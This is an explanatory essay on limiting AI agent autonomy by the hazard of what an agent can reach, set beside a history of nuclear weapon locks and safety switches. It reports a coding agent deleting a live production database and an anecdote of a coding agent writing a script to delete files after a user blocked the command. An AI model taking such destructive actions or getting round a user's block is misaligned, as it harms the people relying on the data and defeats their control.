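# Setting AI autonomy by the danger of what a system can reach

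## Competence, reach and autonomy

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, observes the result and repeats. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers and maintain databases, and must decide how much an agent may do before a person checks its work. They could base this limit on how dangerous the resources and actions available to the agent are, or on how skilled the agent is. The two tests often lead to different limits, and developers and regulators disagree about how much weight to give each.

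On the night of 26 February 2026, a coding agent deleted the live course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026). He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He managed both sites with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and records which ones exist in a "state file". Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure on his new laptop and began to build everything again. He stopped it, told the agent to delete the duplicates, and fetched the old state file. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked the file into the working folder. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes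 every resource on record, as a cleaner way to finish, and Grigorev let it run the command.

By then the record described the live platform, so the command deleted the database, its automatic backups, and the network and machines around it. One table in the database held 1,943,200 rows. AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his account and restored it about 24 hours later.

The command was ordinary, and before the old state file arrived, it would have removed only duplicates that Grigorev wanted gone. In a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to the live system, the same command on the same wrong file would have done almost no harm, because a test copy can be rebuilt in minutes. Grigorev had benefited from that difference as a beginner. In *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with the incident-management company Rootly, he recalled a colleague who gave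 him access to a staging environment (a rehearsal copy of the live system) "because if I broke staging, no big deal."

The agent's competence still mattered. Grigorev told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the live state file into that folder and then run the command. A more careful agent would have checked what the file listed before deleting anything. The incident therefore supports both making agents less error-prone and limiting what they can destroy. Grigorev mostly limited what the agent could destroy. He stopped letting it run Terraform commands, switched on deletion protection and moved backups out of Terraform's control. He kept both sites in one AWS account, though, because separate accounts were too much work for one person.

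### Terms

*Autonomy* is how far an AI system acts without a human deciding or approving each step. Grigorev had given Claude Code high autonomy by running it in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Competence* is what a system can do when it tries, and *propensity* is what it tends to do in use. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how people might lose control of AI systems, makes the same distinction between behaviour under ideal conditions and in real deployments. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that tests often measure whether a system can succeed under given conditions, while many deployments need it to succeed consistently. For example, an agent that can compare a state file with the live system may not do so every time.

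The remaining terms describe the system's surroundings and the people in charge of it. *Hazard* is the worst harm that misuse of a resource or action could cause, however unlikely. For the DataTalks.Club database, the hazard was the permanent loss of two and a half years of student work. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity through which a system can act, such as the AWS credentials on Grigorev's laptop. A *permission* is a rule stating which actions the system may take through an affordance. In the *Playbook*'s example, an agent can open a social media site and read posts but has no permission to publish any.

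*Reach* is everything a system can affect through its tools, credentials, networks and the people who act on its output. People are included because an agent that only writes recommendations still affects what its readers do. *Authorization* is permission for a particular action, given by someone entitled to give it. Grigorev authorized the destroy command, but he was wrong about what it would delete. Nuclear engineers built authorization into weapons with the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code.

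Writers use different terms for reach. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call something close to it "agency". The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, uses "action-space" and gives "capabilities" as a synonym. Elsewhere "capabilities" usually means skill, so a claim that risk grows with an agent's capabilities can be about either skill or access.

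### Autonomy as a design decision

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, so autonomy need not grow with skill. In the paper's example, an agent with the same model, tools and computer is asked each time to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and only the user's role changes.

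The user can take any of five roles while the agent's competence stays the same. As an *operator*, the user plans and runs the research, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on demand. As a *collaborator*, the user edits a shared plan, splits the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback and direction while the agent does the planning and most of the work. The consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take control. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it hits an obstacle, needs a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

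A weak agent can also have more autonomy than a strong one. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a weak agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised, while a strong agent with many tools may stop often for feedback. They doubt that the benefits of the observer level outweigh its risks in most cases, but allow that it may be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's effects can't reach the outside world.

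Companies already give some agents less autonomy than their skill would allow. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two such agents at ExxonMobil. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data and could do the whole job from a goal, but a person supervises it and approves consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt downstream systems. The other advises oil-field engineers but takes no action, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed down a well. Individual users also decide how much autonomy to allow. Using data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. Much of that difference comes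 from users' habits and trust, and little of it can come from the model.

Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates* to make the choice visible to others. Each certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent stays at or below a certain level. A third party, perhaps a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a tool that can change a database or moving it to a new environment, so the certificate depends partly on reach.

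The proposed test is less clear-cut than the concept. Evaluators would first run the agent without help, then add human help in stages until it passed a set score, and infer its autonomy level from the amount of help it needed. But an agent can fail without help either because it lacks skill or because its designers made it ask for approval, and the score alone does not show which.

### Two meanings of a competence limit

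"Limits set by competence" can mean giving more capable systems more freedom or giving them less. The ExxonMobil scheme partly follows the first policy. A pattern-recognition model may run only when a person calls it, while an agent that can complete open-ended work from a goal may, at most, act without approval of each step. Competence sets the maximum autonomy an agent can have, and a review of the risks determines how much of it the agent gets.

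Under the other policy, skill counts as a danger, so more capable systems get more restrictions. Large AI developers follow this policy when they publish capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous competence at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop.

The same test result can thus support opposite decisions. Suppose an agent's success rate on server administration rises from 80% to 99%. This brings the agent closer to getting access to live servers if skill is treated as a qualification, but it is a reason for tighter limits if skill is treated as a danger, because an agent that knows servers this well is also better at finding stray passwords and getting round blocks. Grigorev repeated to Rootly a story he had seen on Twitter, in which a user blocked a deletion command and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote a Python script that deleted the files anyway. This is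 only an anecdote, but it shows how a capable agent can get round a restriction that would stop a less capable one.

Giving more skilled systems more autonomy makes sense when a system is trying to do what its user wants and sometimes gets it wrong, since more skill then means fewer accidents. Giving them less autonomy makes sense when the system, or the person directing it, may be pursuing something harmful, since more skill then means more damage. A competence score can't determine which case applies to a deployment, because it doesn't measure the system's propensities or identify who is directing it.

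### Expected harm

A simple relation connects these ideas:

*expected harm = chance of a wrong action × harm that action can do*

For an agent that takes several kinds of action, the total is the sum of each product multiplied by the number of actions of that kind. The relation has the same two parts as the definition of risk in the EU's AI Act, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. IMDA sorts the features of an agent in much the same way. It lists autonomy and task complexity under likelihood, and lists the power to change data and whether the change can be reversed under impact.

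Suppose an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong in each of three deployments (all figures are invented for illustration). A misread document wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, assuming the documents hold nothing secret. A bad edit to a test server costs $50 to repair. A payment to the wrong account loses $20,000.

| Deployment | Harm of one wrong action | Expected harm per action | Actions per day | Expected harm per day |
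|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | $1 | $0.01 | 1,000 | $10 |
| Editing a test server | $50 | $0.50 | 100 | $50 |
| Moving money | $20,000 | $200 | 5 | $1,000 |

The agent is equally competent in every row, but the expected harm of one payment is 20,000 times that of one reading. To make a payment as safe as a test-server edit just by improving the agent's skill, developers would have to cut its error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 40,000.

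If a single agent does all three jobs, its expected harm is $1,060 a day. Halving its error rate, which might take a new model, reduces that to $530. Removing its permission to make payments reduces it to $60 with no gain in skill. Lowering its autonomy for payments alone reduces it to $160, if a person checks each payment and catches nine out of ten wrong ones.

In general, removing a permission reduces expected harm more than halving the error rate does whenever that permission accounts for more than half of the harm. If its share is less than half, halving the error rate helps more. For example, if the bank caps each payment at $100, payments add only $5 a day to a total of $65, so removing them saves $5, while halving the error rate saves $32.50. Actual use may often look more like the uncapped case, because a few permissions can carry most of the risk when the gravest harms come from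 a small share of actions. Anthropic had its Claude model classify almost a million tool calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

The relation does not count the value of the work, such as the useful payments an agent could make if it were not barred from making any. It also treats the error rate as the same everywhere, when reach can raise it. IMDA lists access to external systems under both likelihood and impact, because an agent that reads the open web can also pick up an attacker's instructions there. Finally, the relation gives a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion dollars the same expected harm as a certain loss of $1,000, though few firms would treat them alike. This is why hazard has a separate definition that ignores probability.

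The three main approaches set an agent's autonomy by its reach, its competence, or both. Under the first, the more harm an agent could do with the resources and actions available to it, the less it may do without a human, however skilled it is. The second uses measured skill, either to give more freedom to agents that have proven reliable or to restrict agents with dangerous abilities. Under the third, hazard determines which actions need authorization or stay out of the agent's reach altogether, and competence determines how freely the agent may act within those bounds.

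## Locks that separated holding a nuclear weapon from using it

A rule requiring authorization for dangerous actions does little if whoever holds the equipment can act without authorization. American weapon designers faced this problem in 1960, when US nuclear bombs hung under the wings of other countries' aircraft. In November and December of that year, members and staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases in Europe. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them as an adviser.

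In Germany and Turkey, the inspectors found fighters on alert with an allied pilot in the cockpit and a working American bomb on board. The United States was supposed to keep custody of the bomb. Garwin (2015) writes in *Harold M. Agnew* that in Germany, custody meant a lone American soldier at the end of the runway with an automatic rifle, ready to shoot if an armed aircraft tried to take off. By another account, an 18-year-old sentry told the inspectors that he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

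The pilot had the weapon, the aircraft and the training to use both. He lacked only authorization, and the bomb would work without it.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapon designers summarize their requirements as "always/never". A weapon must always work when an authorized person orders its use, and it must never explode otherwise. The "never" requirement covers both accidents and deliberate unauthorized acts. *Use control* refers to the devices and procedures that permit authorized use and prevent or delay deliberate unauthorized use.

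The two halves of the requirement conflict, because every lock adds a part that can fail and a code that can go missing. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, estimates the chance that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to commit a weapon. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* notes that the command does not combine this figure with its figures for weapon reliability, so the overall chance is unknown. If each were 95% and the two were independent, a weapon would work as ordered about 90% of the time. Adding a lock whose code arrived 99% of the time would lower that by almost one percentage point.

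For much of the Cold War, the wish for weapons that would always be ready to use overrode concern for their safety. Bruce Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer who became a critic of US nuclear policy, drew this conclusion from Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents. In his summary, even presidents and defence secretaries often did not know how large the dangers were.

### From a coded switch to a presidential order

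The lock began as a safety device. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, were fitting warheads with switches that closed only when they sensed the conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile. Demolition charges never go through such conditions, because soldiers put them in place by hand. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that could work in these weapons. It sat inside the weapon case and closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, an internal history (Stevens, 2001), calls the pulses a code, though not in a cryptographic sense.

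Two of Wilkes's colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, described the switch to Agnew at a routine briefing in 1960. After the European tour, Agnew realised that the same switch could keep a bomb unusable until someone in authority sent the code. Fred Iklé had already proposed such a lock in a 1958 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, but according to Garwin, Agnew learned of that report only in 2012.

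Agnew set out the idea in a memo that the heads of Los Alamos and Sandia sent to Washington on 5 January 1961. The operator would plug a control box into a connector that anyone could reach on the outside of the weapon, perhaps near an access door. A cable would carry the coded signal from there to a small decoder buried deep inside, where almost nobody could reach it. The decoder would compare the signal with a stored code, which custodians could reset. If they matched, an output switch would close and complete the arming circuits, which would otherwise stay open.

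In an implosion bomb, a bank of capacitors stores electrical energy and releases it to the detonators. Agnew's switch stopped the bank from charging. Breaking the circuit closer to the explosive would have required 92 switches in one older bomb, one for each detonation point. It would also have let a locked bomb sit charged and armed.

Officials argued about the idea for more than a year. *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961), a top-secret State Department memo, supported a locking device and criticised a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on readiness and safety. Three high-level committees studied the question in 1961 and early 1962. Stevens records that some of the studies favoured no hardware, on the view that guards and other security measures were enough. In 1962 General Maxwell Taylor, a military adviser to President Kennedy, pointed out that the designers needed to know who in the chain of command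 would hold the code, a question that engineering could not settle.

Kennedy decided the matter on 6 June 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, in US as well as allied hands. It rested on a review by Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, who listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

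1. stop a single deranged person;
2. meet the legal and political requirement of US control;
3. prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
4. make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing precautions had already met the first aim, at least partly. He expected the available locks to add "probably decisive" protection against individuals and to deter unauthorized use by the troops who held the weapons. The fourth aim could not be met until someone built a weapon that would destroy itself when a thief tried to bypass the lock.

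He also gave Kennedy five options. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. It would cost $2.9 million, and installation would finish by June 1963. Kennedy chose the largest, which included American forces, weapons based in Britain and the attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. It would cost about $23 million, with a target date of August 1964. The cost appears to have grown. Garwin, who helped push the project through the White House, recalls a later calculation of $20,000 for each of 7,000 weapons, or $140 million.

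Wiesner wrote in his review that any level of command could hold the code to the locks, including the American custodial officer standing next to the weapon. If that officer held it, the weapon would be as ready for use as it had been before. The lock could separate possession from use only if the person with the bomb did not also have the code.

### Code lengths and features

Sandia's original term was "prescribed action link", according to Stevens. The armed services objected and insisted on "permissive action link", or PAL. The early devices were simple. Where a bomb could not easily take the electromechanical switch, technicians put a mechanical combination lock over the socket for its arming plug. Units with artillery shells and short-range missiles were to keep the arming plugs in safes that would destroy their contents if someone broke in. The plan had no hardware for the Davy Crockett,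 a nuclear missile. Wiesner called it a particularly difficult problem because it was so small and likely to be so close to the front.

Later models came in lettered categories. Public accounts differ on some details, such as whether the first electromechanical locks used four-digit or five-digit codes, but agree on how the locks developed overall.

| Type | Code length | Main features |
|---|---|---|
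| Mechanical lock | 3 digits, later 4 or 5 | Covers a socket, blocks a circuit or closes off the arming controls |
| CAT A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads; the crew plugs in a portable box |
| CAT B | 4 digits | For bombs; fewer wires, so a pilot can enter the code from the cockpit; custodians can check the code, relock the weapon and change the code |
| CAT C | 6 digits | Locks up after too many wrong codes |
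| CAT D | 6 digits | Accepts several codes, including ones for training and for disabling the weapon |
| CAT F | 12 digits | Longer code, with at least partly electronic control |

Each feature dealt with a particular way control could fail. The longer mechanical combinations allowed *split knowledge*, in which two people each know half the code and neither can open the lock alone. Rekeying, or changing the code, made the old code useless to anyone who had copied it or had left the unit. CAT D's multiple codes let a headquarters unlock one group of weapons with a single transmission and leave the rest locked. They also let crews practise, because a training code produced a realistic response without unlocking anything.

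The limit on tries mattered because a thief could otherwise find a short code by trying every value. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so a thief who could enter one every ten seconds would try them all in about 28 hours. The real limits are secret, but if a six-digit lock allowed ten tries, for example, the thief's chance of finding the code would be one in 100,000. Garwin writes that a weapon that received too many false codes would lock permanently and have to be remanufactured.

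### Bypassing the lock

A thief can defeat a lock by finding the code or by bypassing the mechanism. Sandia first tested whether a thief could find the code. Wilkes's switch was noisy, and the engineers worried that someone could work out the numbers by listening to it. They gave a prototype to the National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking service, where specialists tried for about two weeks to pick it and failed. John Kane, who worked in the same Sandia division as Wilkes, was not satisfied. After some experiments in secluded buildings, he found a way to pick it. Stevens takes the episode as a sign that deep knowledge of small switches may matter more to a tester than independence from the designer.

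The early PAL was a switch in an electrical circuit, and someone who opened the case and reached the wires on either side of the switch could join them to bypass it. Fixing a noisy switch or lengthening the code would not prevent this. A technician with the weapon's drawings, some tools and a few undisturbed hours was therefore more dangerous than someone patiently guessing codes.

At first the designers tried to make the wires hard to find. They buried the switch deep in the weapon and marked it misleadingly, so that nobody without the manual could tell what it did. This delayed only people who lacked the manual, and many copies existed. In 1961, Stevens examined the technical publications for two thermonuclear weapons and warned that they gave too many readers too much detail about the electrical circuits.

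In 1961, engineers at Livermore, the country's second nuclear design laboratory, instead assumed that an intruder would eventually get in, and tried to ensure that breaking in would ruin the weapon. In the later versions that public accounts describe, a protective skin surrounds the PAL or the whole weapon. Penetrating it sets off a mechanism that damages vital parts, so the weapon must go back to the factory. Some designs may do this quietly, by destroying internal components. One unconfirmed report describes a small explosive charge that would deform the plutonium core, which the thief would then have to machine again.

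An intruder with enough skill and patience can defeat a lock that only delays him, because he loses nothing but time when an attempt fails. With tamper disablement, a failed attempt destroys the thing he wants, so he has to get everything right on a weapon he has no chance to practise on. According to one public account from 1987, even a thief with a full set of drawings and the abilities of a national laboratory could not set off such a weapon without the code.

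That confidence is hard for an outsider to check. Stevens writes that Sandia took over the work in 1963 with no performance specification, because nobody had defined the threats or the proper responses to them. The laboratory set up teams of "blackhats", staff and contractors who attacked designs as an enemy would, and used their results in place of a specification. Sandia finished development by mid-1965, then shelved the technology to wait for a customer and disbanded the team. Public accounts say the technology was used in the later CAT D and CAT F locks.

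Disablement can also undermine the "always" side, because a weapon that can ruin itself may do so by mistake or because an enemy has found out how to trigger it. The protective skin reportedly senses X-rays, which an intruder might use to look inside. Nuclear explosions also give off X-rays, so a defender who used one against incoming warheads might set off the disablement. How the designers balanced these risks is secret.

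Most details of how the locks work are secret. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) draws on years of library research and freedom-of-information requests by Bellovin, a computer scientist who never held a clearance. He suggests that early permissive action links (PALs) used rotors like those in wartime cipher machines to control the high-voltage supply, and that newer ones may use the code to decrypt signals inside the weapon. These are guesses, and he writes that he still knows nothing definite about how PALs work. Agnew's memo confirms the general principle of interrupting the arming circuits, at least for the 1961 design. Bellovin draws a lesson for computer security from this principle, which is to find the one path that every use must take and block it.

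### Unlocking a weapon and ordering its use

A PAL code makes a weapon capable of arming. The order to use the weapon is a separate message, which carries its own codes to show that it is genuine. A crew needs both, because the PAL code gives it no authority to use the weapon and a valid order doesn't unlock it.

The president alone has the power to give the order. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this "sole authority" to a policy paper that the National Security Council adopted in 1948, and notes that the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. The authority is based mostly on policy and tradition, with legal support from the president's role as commander-in-chief. The president identifies himself with codes on a card that he carries. The FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's card from a hospital bin after the attempt on his life in 1981, and Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months.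 Someone who found a card might have tried to pose as the president, but could not have unlocked a bomb with it, because it holds authorization codes rather than PAL codes. The PAL codes are stored in encrypted form at air bases, and Bellovin suggests that an order might include the key to decrypt them.

A government can also change who may use nuclear weapons without changing the locks. If an enemy could stop retaliation by killing the president, it would have a reason to strike first. To remove that reason, presidents have authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. Declassified documents confirm this *predelegation*, though its present extent is secret. These commanders also need access to the unlocking codes to use their authority. The locks therefore enforce the government's policy on who may hold the codes, whether that policy is strict or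 loose.

A permissive action link (PAL) also offers little protection once the codes have been released. It works best in peacetime, while weapons are in storage or in transit. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, an essay on limited nuclear war, argues that unauthorized launch becomes more likely after a first limited strike, because fighting a war requires flexibility that is incompatible with tight control.

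### Resistance and wider dispersal

Many officers disliked the locks. They resented the suggestion that the military could not be trusted, and they feared that a faulty lock or missing code would leave them with unusable weapons in a war. Stevens, who worked with both sides, met retired and serving officers who still resented the locks decades later. Some believed that civilians had forced the locks on them and made retaliation less likely to succeed.

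The worry about reliability was reasonable. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, from 1961, records Wiesner mentioning a four-hour communication delay among the problems of control in Europe. A base might be destroyed before a code delayed that long arrived. When PALs reached the field, their batteries and chargers began to fail, and Sandia sent two engineers to Europe to help. The worry that some officers needed watching was also reasonable. One general who served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, later said he had worried about Power's stability, because Power was in a position to launch the bomber and missile force himself.

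Many commanders came to accept the locks because they helped with the commanders' own plans. In Garwin's account, an Air Force commander saw that he could spread his weapons more widely if they had locks. Weapons scattered near the front are harder to destroy in one attack than weapons kept at a few central sites, but they are also harder to guard and easier to capture. A PAL reduces what the captor gains. Bellovin also explains the generals' acceptance of the device this way.

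This makes the locks' effect on total risk uncertain. If a lock makes the misuse of each weapon ten times less likely, and commanders respond by placing ten times as many weapons within easy reach of an enemy or a rebellious ally, the expected number of misuses stays the same. The locks did improve control over each weapon, but riskier deployment offset part of that gain. It is unclear how many more weapons were sent forward because of the locks.

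### Slow installation and the Navy

The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the lock programme ahead of almost everything else. Some locks were in place before then, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had none during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy therefore had the Joint Chiefs tell the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without presidential permission.

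Henry Kissinger later assured President Nixon, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, that all nuclear bombs in Europe had equipment to prevent unauthorized arming. But in 1974, when two NATO members (apparently Greece and Turkey) came close to war, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger discovered that many tactical weapons had no permissive action link (PAL). Both statements may be true, because Kissinger wrote only of bombs, while Schlesinger's concern included other tactical weapons such as shells and missile warheads. Fitting PALs to the rest took about two more years. In 1981, almost twenty years after Kennedy's order, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks, which lacked most of the protections of later PAL categories.

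Some accounts say that the Navy fitted PALs to all its weapons by 1996 or 1997, and others say that submarine warheads have never had them. They conflict mostly because they use "PAL" for two different things. Bellovin writes more carefully that the Navy had added "a use control system" to its submarine missiles by 1997. Based on descriptions of launch procedure, this is probably a coded lock on the submarine's launch equipment. The crew needs a key from a safe that nobody on board can open until the combination arrives with the launch order. The warheads themselves most likely still have no coded lock. Before the change, a submarine crew could physically launch without a code from outside, and control depended on several keys and the cooperation of many people on board.

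The Navy had reasons to want an exception. A submarine at sea is hard to capture and carries no foreign custodians, so the problem that Agnew saw in Germany did not arise. It is also hard to reach by radio. Bellovin notes that the signals that reach a deeply submerged submarine carry about one bit a minute. A twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so sending it would take about 40 minutes, plus the time to send anything needed to prove it genuine. A submarine can receive faster signals nearer the surface, but it is easier to find there.

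### The eight zeros

The question of who should know the code arose most clearly with Minuteman missiles, the main land-based nuclear force in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on PALs for these missiles until a feasibility study was complete. The missiles later got a coded lock in their launch system. Blair's *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) reports that Strategic Air Command set all the codes to 00000000 because it feared they would be unavailable in a crisis. Blair also reports asking Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks, which McNamara had believed were working.

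The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked for an explanation. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported the Air Force's reply that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) repeated his claim in more detail, writing that until 1977 crews had to set a panel in the underground control centre to eight zeros before they turned their launch keys. He said that all the crews knew the number and that the missiles would not have accepted the launch command without it. He cited the wording of a Minuteman manual as support.

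Blair's account of how crews set the panel is more convincing than the Air Force's. He had served as a launch officer and cited a written instruction, while the Air Force gave a flat denial. That denial might also be literally true without contradicting him, since nobody has ever launched a Minuteman in war. But not all the records that would settle the matter are public. Even with the zeros, one officer could not have started a war alone, because a launch still needed several people to cooperate.

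If Blair is right, the force's code lock gave civilian leaders no additional control for more than a decade, and the defence secretary did not know. The lock worked as designed, but its operators had given the code to the people with the weapons, which Wiesner's review had allowed for.

### Ukraine after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on Ukraine's territory. In the usual account, Ukraine possessed these weapons but could not fire them, because Moscow controlled the electronic locks and command system they depended on. This is the largest known case of its kind. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to the weapons' destruction and to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

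Less is certain about Soviet locks than about Soviet command. The United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, and Bellovin writes that the Soviets declined it. They preferred to split control among the military, the KGB and a political officer, who watched one another. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, says the Soviets never had PALs of their own. A former Soviet general implies that they had technical controls at some point, and according to other accounts they had a system much like the American one. The public record does not show which Soviet warheads had a coded lock in 1991, or how hard it would have been to bypass.

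The difference matters because officers who watch one another on Moscow's behalf may change sides when the state breaks up, while a coded switch works the same whatever their loyalties. Even if the warheads had strong locks, Ukraine held them for years and had its own missile factories and nuclear scientists. With enough time and money, it might have removed the controls or rebuilt the warheads around new ones. There is therefore good reason to say that Ukraine lacked operational control while it was deciding what to do, since the launch codes and the chain of command ran through Moscow, but much less reason to say that it could never have gained control.

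## Protection against accidents and lone operators

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that protects a weapon against deliberate misuse. It does much less against a fire, which can burn through insulation and let current bypass the lock. Weapon engineers therefore treat *safety* (preventing accidental detonation) separately from *security* (preventing deliberate misuse).

One device rarely protects well against both thieves and accidents. A thief can read manuals and learn from failed attempts, so a security device depends on secrets and on ways to change them. Secrecy adds no protection against accidents, which can combine heat, impact and stray voltage in ways that nobody foresaw. A safety device must therefore behave predictably even while the weapon around it is breaking up.

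The modern safety switches in American nuclear weapons open only when they receive a particular signal, but that signal is usually unclassified and never changes. Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, write that the visible seals and warnings on the crew's controls are meant for the "friendly fiddler", a well-meaning person who touches the wrong thing. A determined enemy who knew the signal and could reach the wiring would easily get past the switch.

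### The Goldsboro crash

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after a structural failure in its right wing. Three of the eight crew died. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, fell from the wreck.

A Mark 39 armed itself in stages as it fell, and most stages depended on a sign that the drop was real. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a Sandia review from 1987 that reconstructs what happened to the first bomb:

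1. The twisting of the bomb bay pulled out a safety pin, which the crew would normally have removed with a cord from the cockpit.
2. As the bomb fell away, a cable pulled free and a generator supplied internal power.
3. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

The ready/safe switch stopped that signal. It needed a 28-volt pulse from the cockpit, and the crew had never sent one.

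Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969. According to Lincoln Daily News (2013), he counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb. One did not work in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more. He described the last as "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" (quoted in KVPR, 2013).

The switch worked as designed. But a Sandia film that Wellerstein describes mentions some 30 other incidents in which ready/safe switches had operated by accident. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how often crews and technicians handled such switches, but the incidents are enough to show that the country was relying on a weak part.

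The second bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that the impact turned this bomb's switch to "armed" and broke the electrical contacts the switch needed. Sandia's accounts conflict on whether the bomb's conventional explosive went off.

If the bomb's four safeguards each failed one time in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, all four would fail together one time in 100 million. But the bomb was already in the air and the break-up had removed two safeguards at once, so the chance of a detonation was the chance that the last switch would fail.

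### Making a damaged weapon predictable

Earlier engineers had calculated the risk of accidents from assumptions about how weapons break. For example, they expected a fire to melt soldered joints and open the circuits. Plummer and Greenwood, in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, write that some of these assumptions had no technical basis. Burnt wiring can behave unpredictably, and 28 volts can easily reach a switch that should receive that voltage only from the crew.

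Sandia began a new safety programme in 1968. According to Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*, the programme led to the approach now known as Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. Designers stopped trying to predict how every part would fail, and made safety depend on a few parts they could test thoroughly.

Weapon designers put the parts essential for detonation inside an *exclusion region*, a volume surrounded by a barrier that blocks electrical and other energy. A barrier that always blocked all energy would also prevent intentional detonation, so it needs a gate. The gate is a *strong link*, a rugged mechanical switch that blocks current until it receives one specific signal. Most designs put two strong links in series, so that energy must pass through both.

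Because no barrier survives every fire, designers include a *weak link*, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early in an accident. It is often the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. In a jet-fuel fire, the capacitor should melt before the barrier or the strong links fail, so the weapon can no longer detonate. This works only if the weak link heats up at least as quickly as the strong links. In the first generation, from the 1970s, the capacitor was not always close to the strong links, and Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that a local hot spot could have damaged a strong link first.

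The two strong links usually respond to different evidence. An *intent* link needs a signal that starts with a deliberate human act, while a *trajectory* link needs one that the weapon produces or releases only after sensors detect a real flight. Sandia Lab News (2013) describes a missile warhead that has two strong links and an acceleration switch like those Sandia was fitting before PALs.

Flight sensors are less helpful for bombs, because a bomb that falls from a broken aircraft moves much like one that a crew drops. The pressure switches at Goldsboro detected a real fall. In the B61 bomb, the trajectory link therefore cannot receive its signal until the intent link has received the right one.

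### The unique signal

The intent link has to respond to the crew but not to anything that damaged wiring might send. Its *unique signal* is a series of 24 events, each of which is one of two types, such as a long or a short pulse. A mechanism in the link compares each event with a pattern, typically cut into steel teeth. A correct event moves the mechanism forward one step, and a wrong one locks it.

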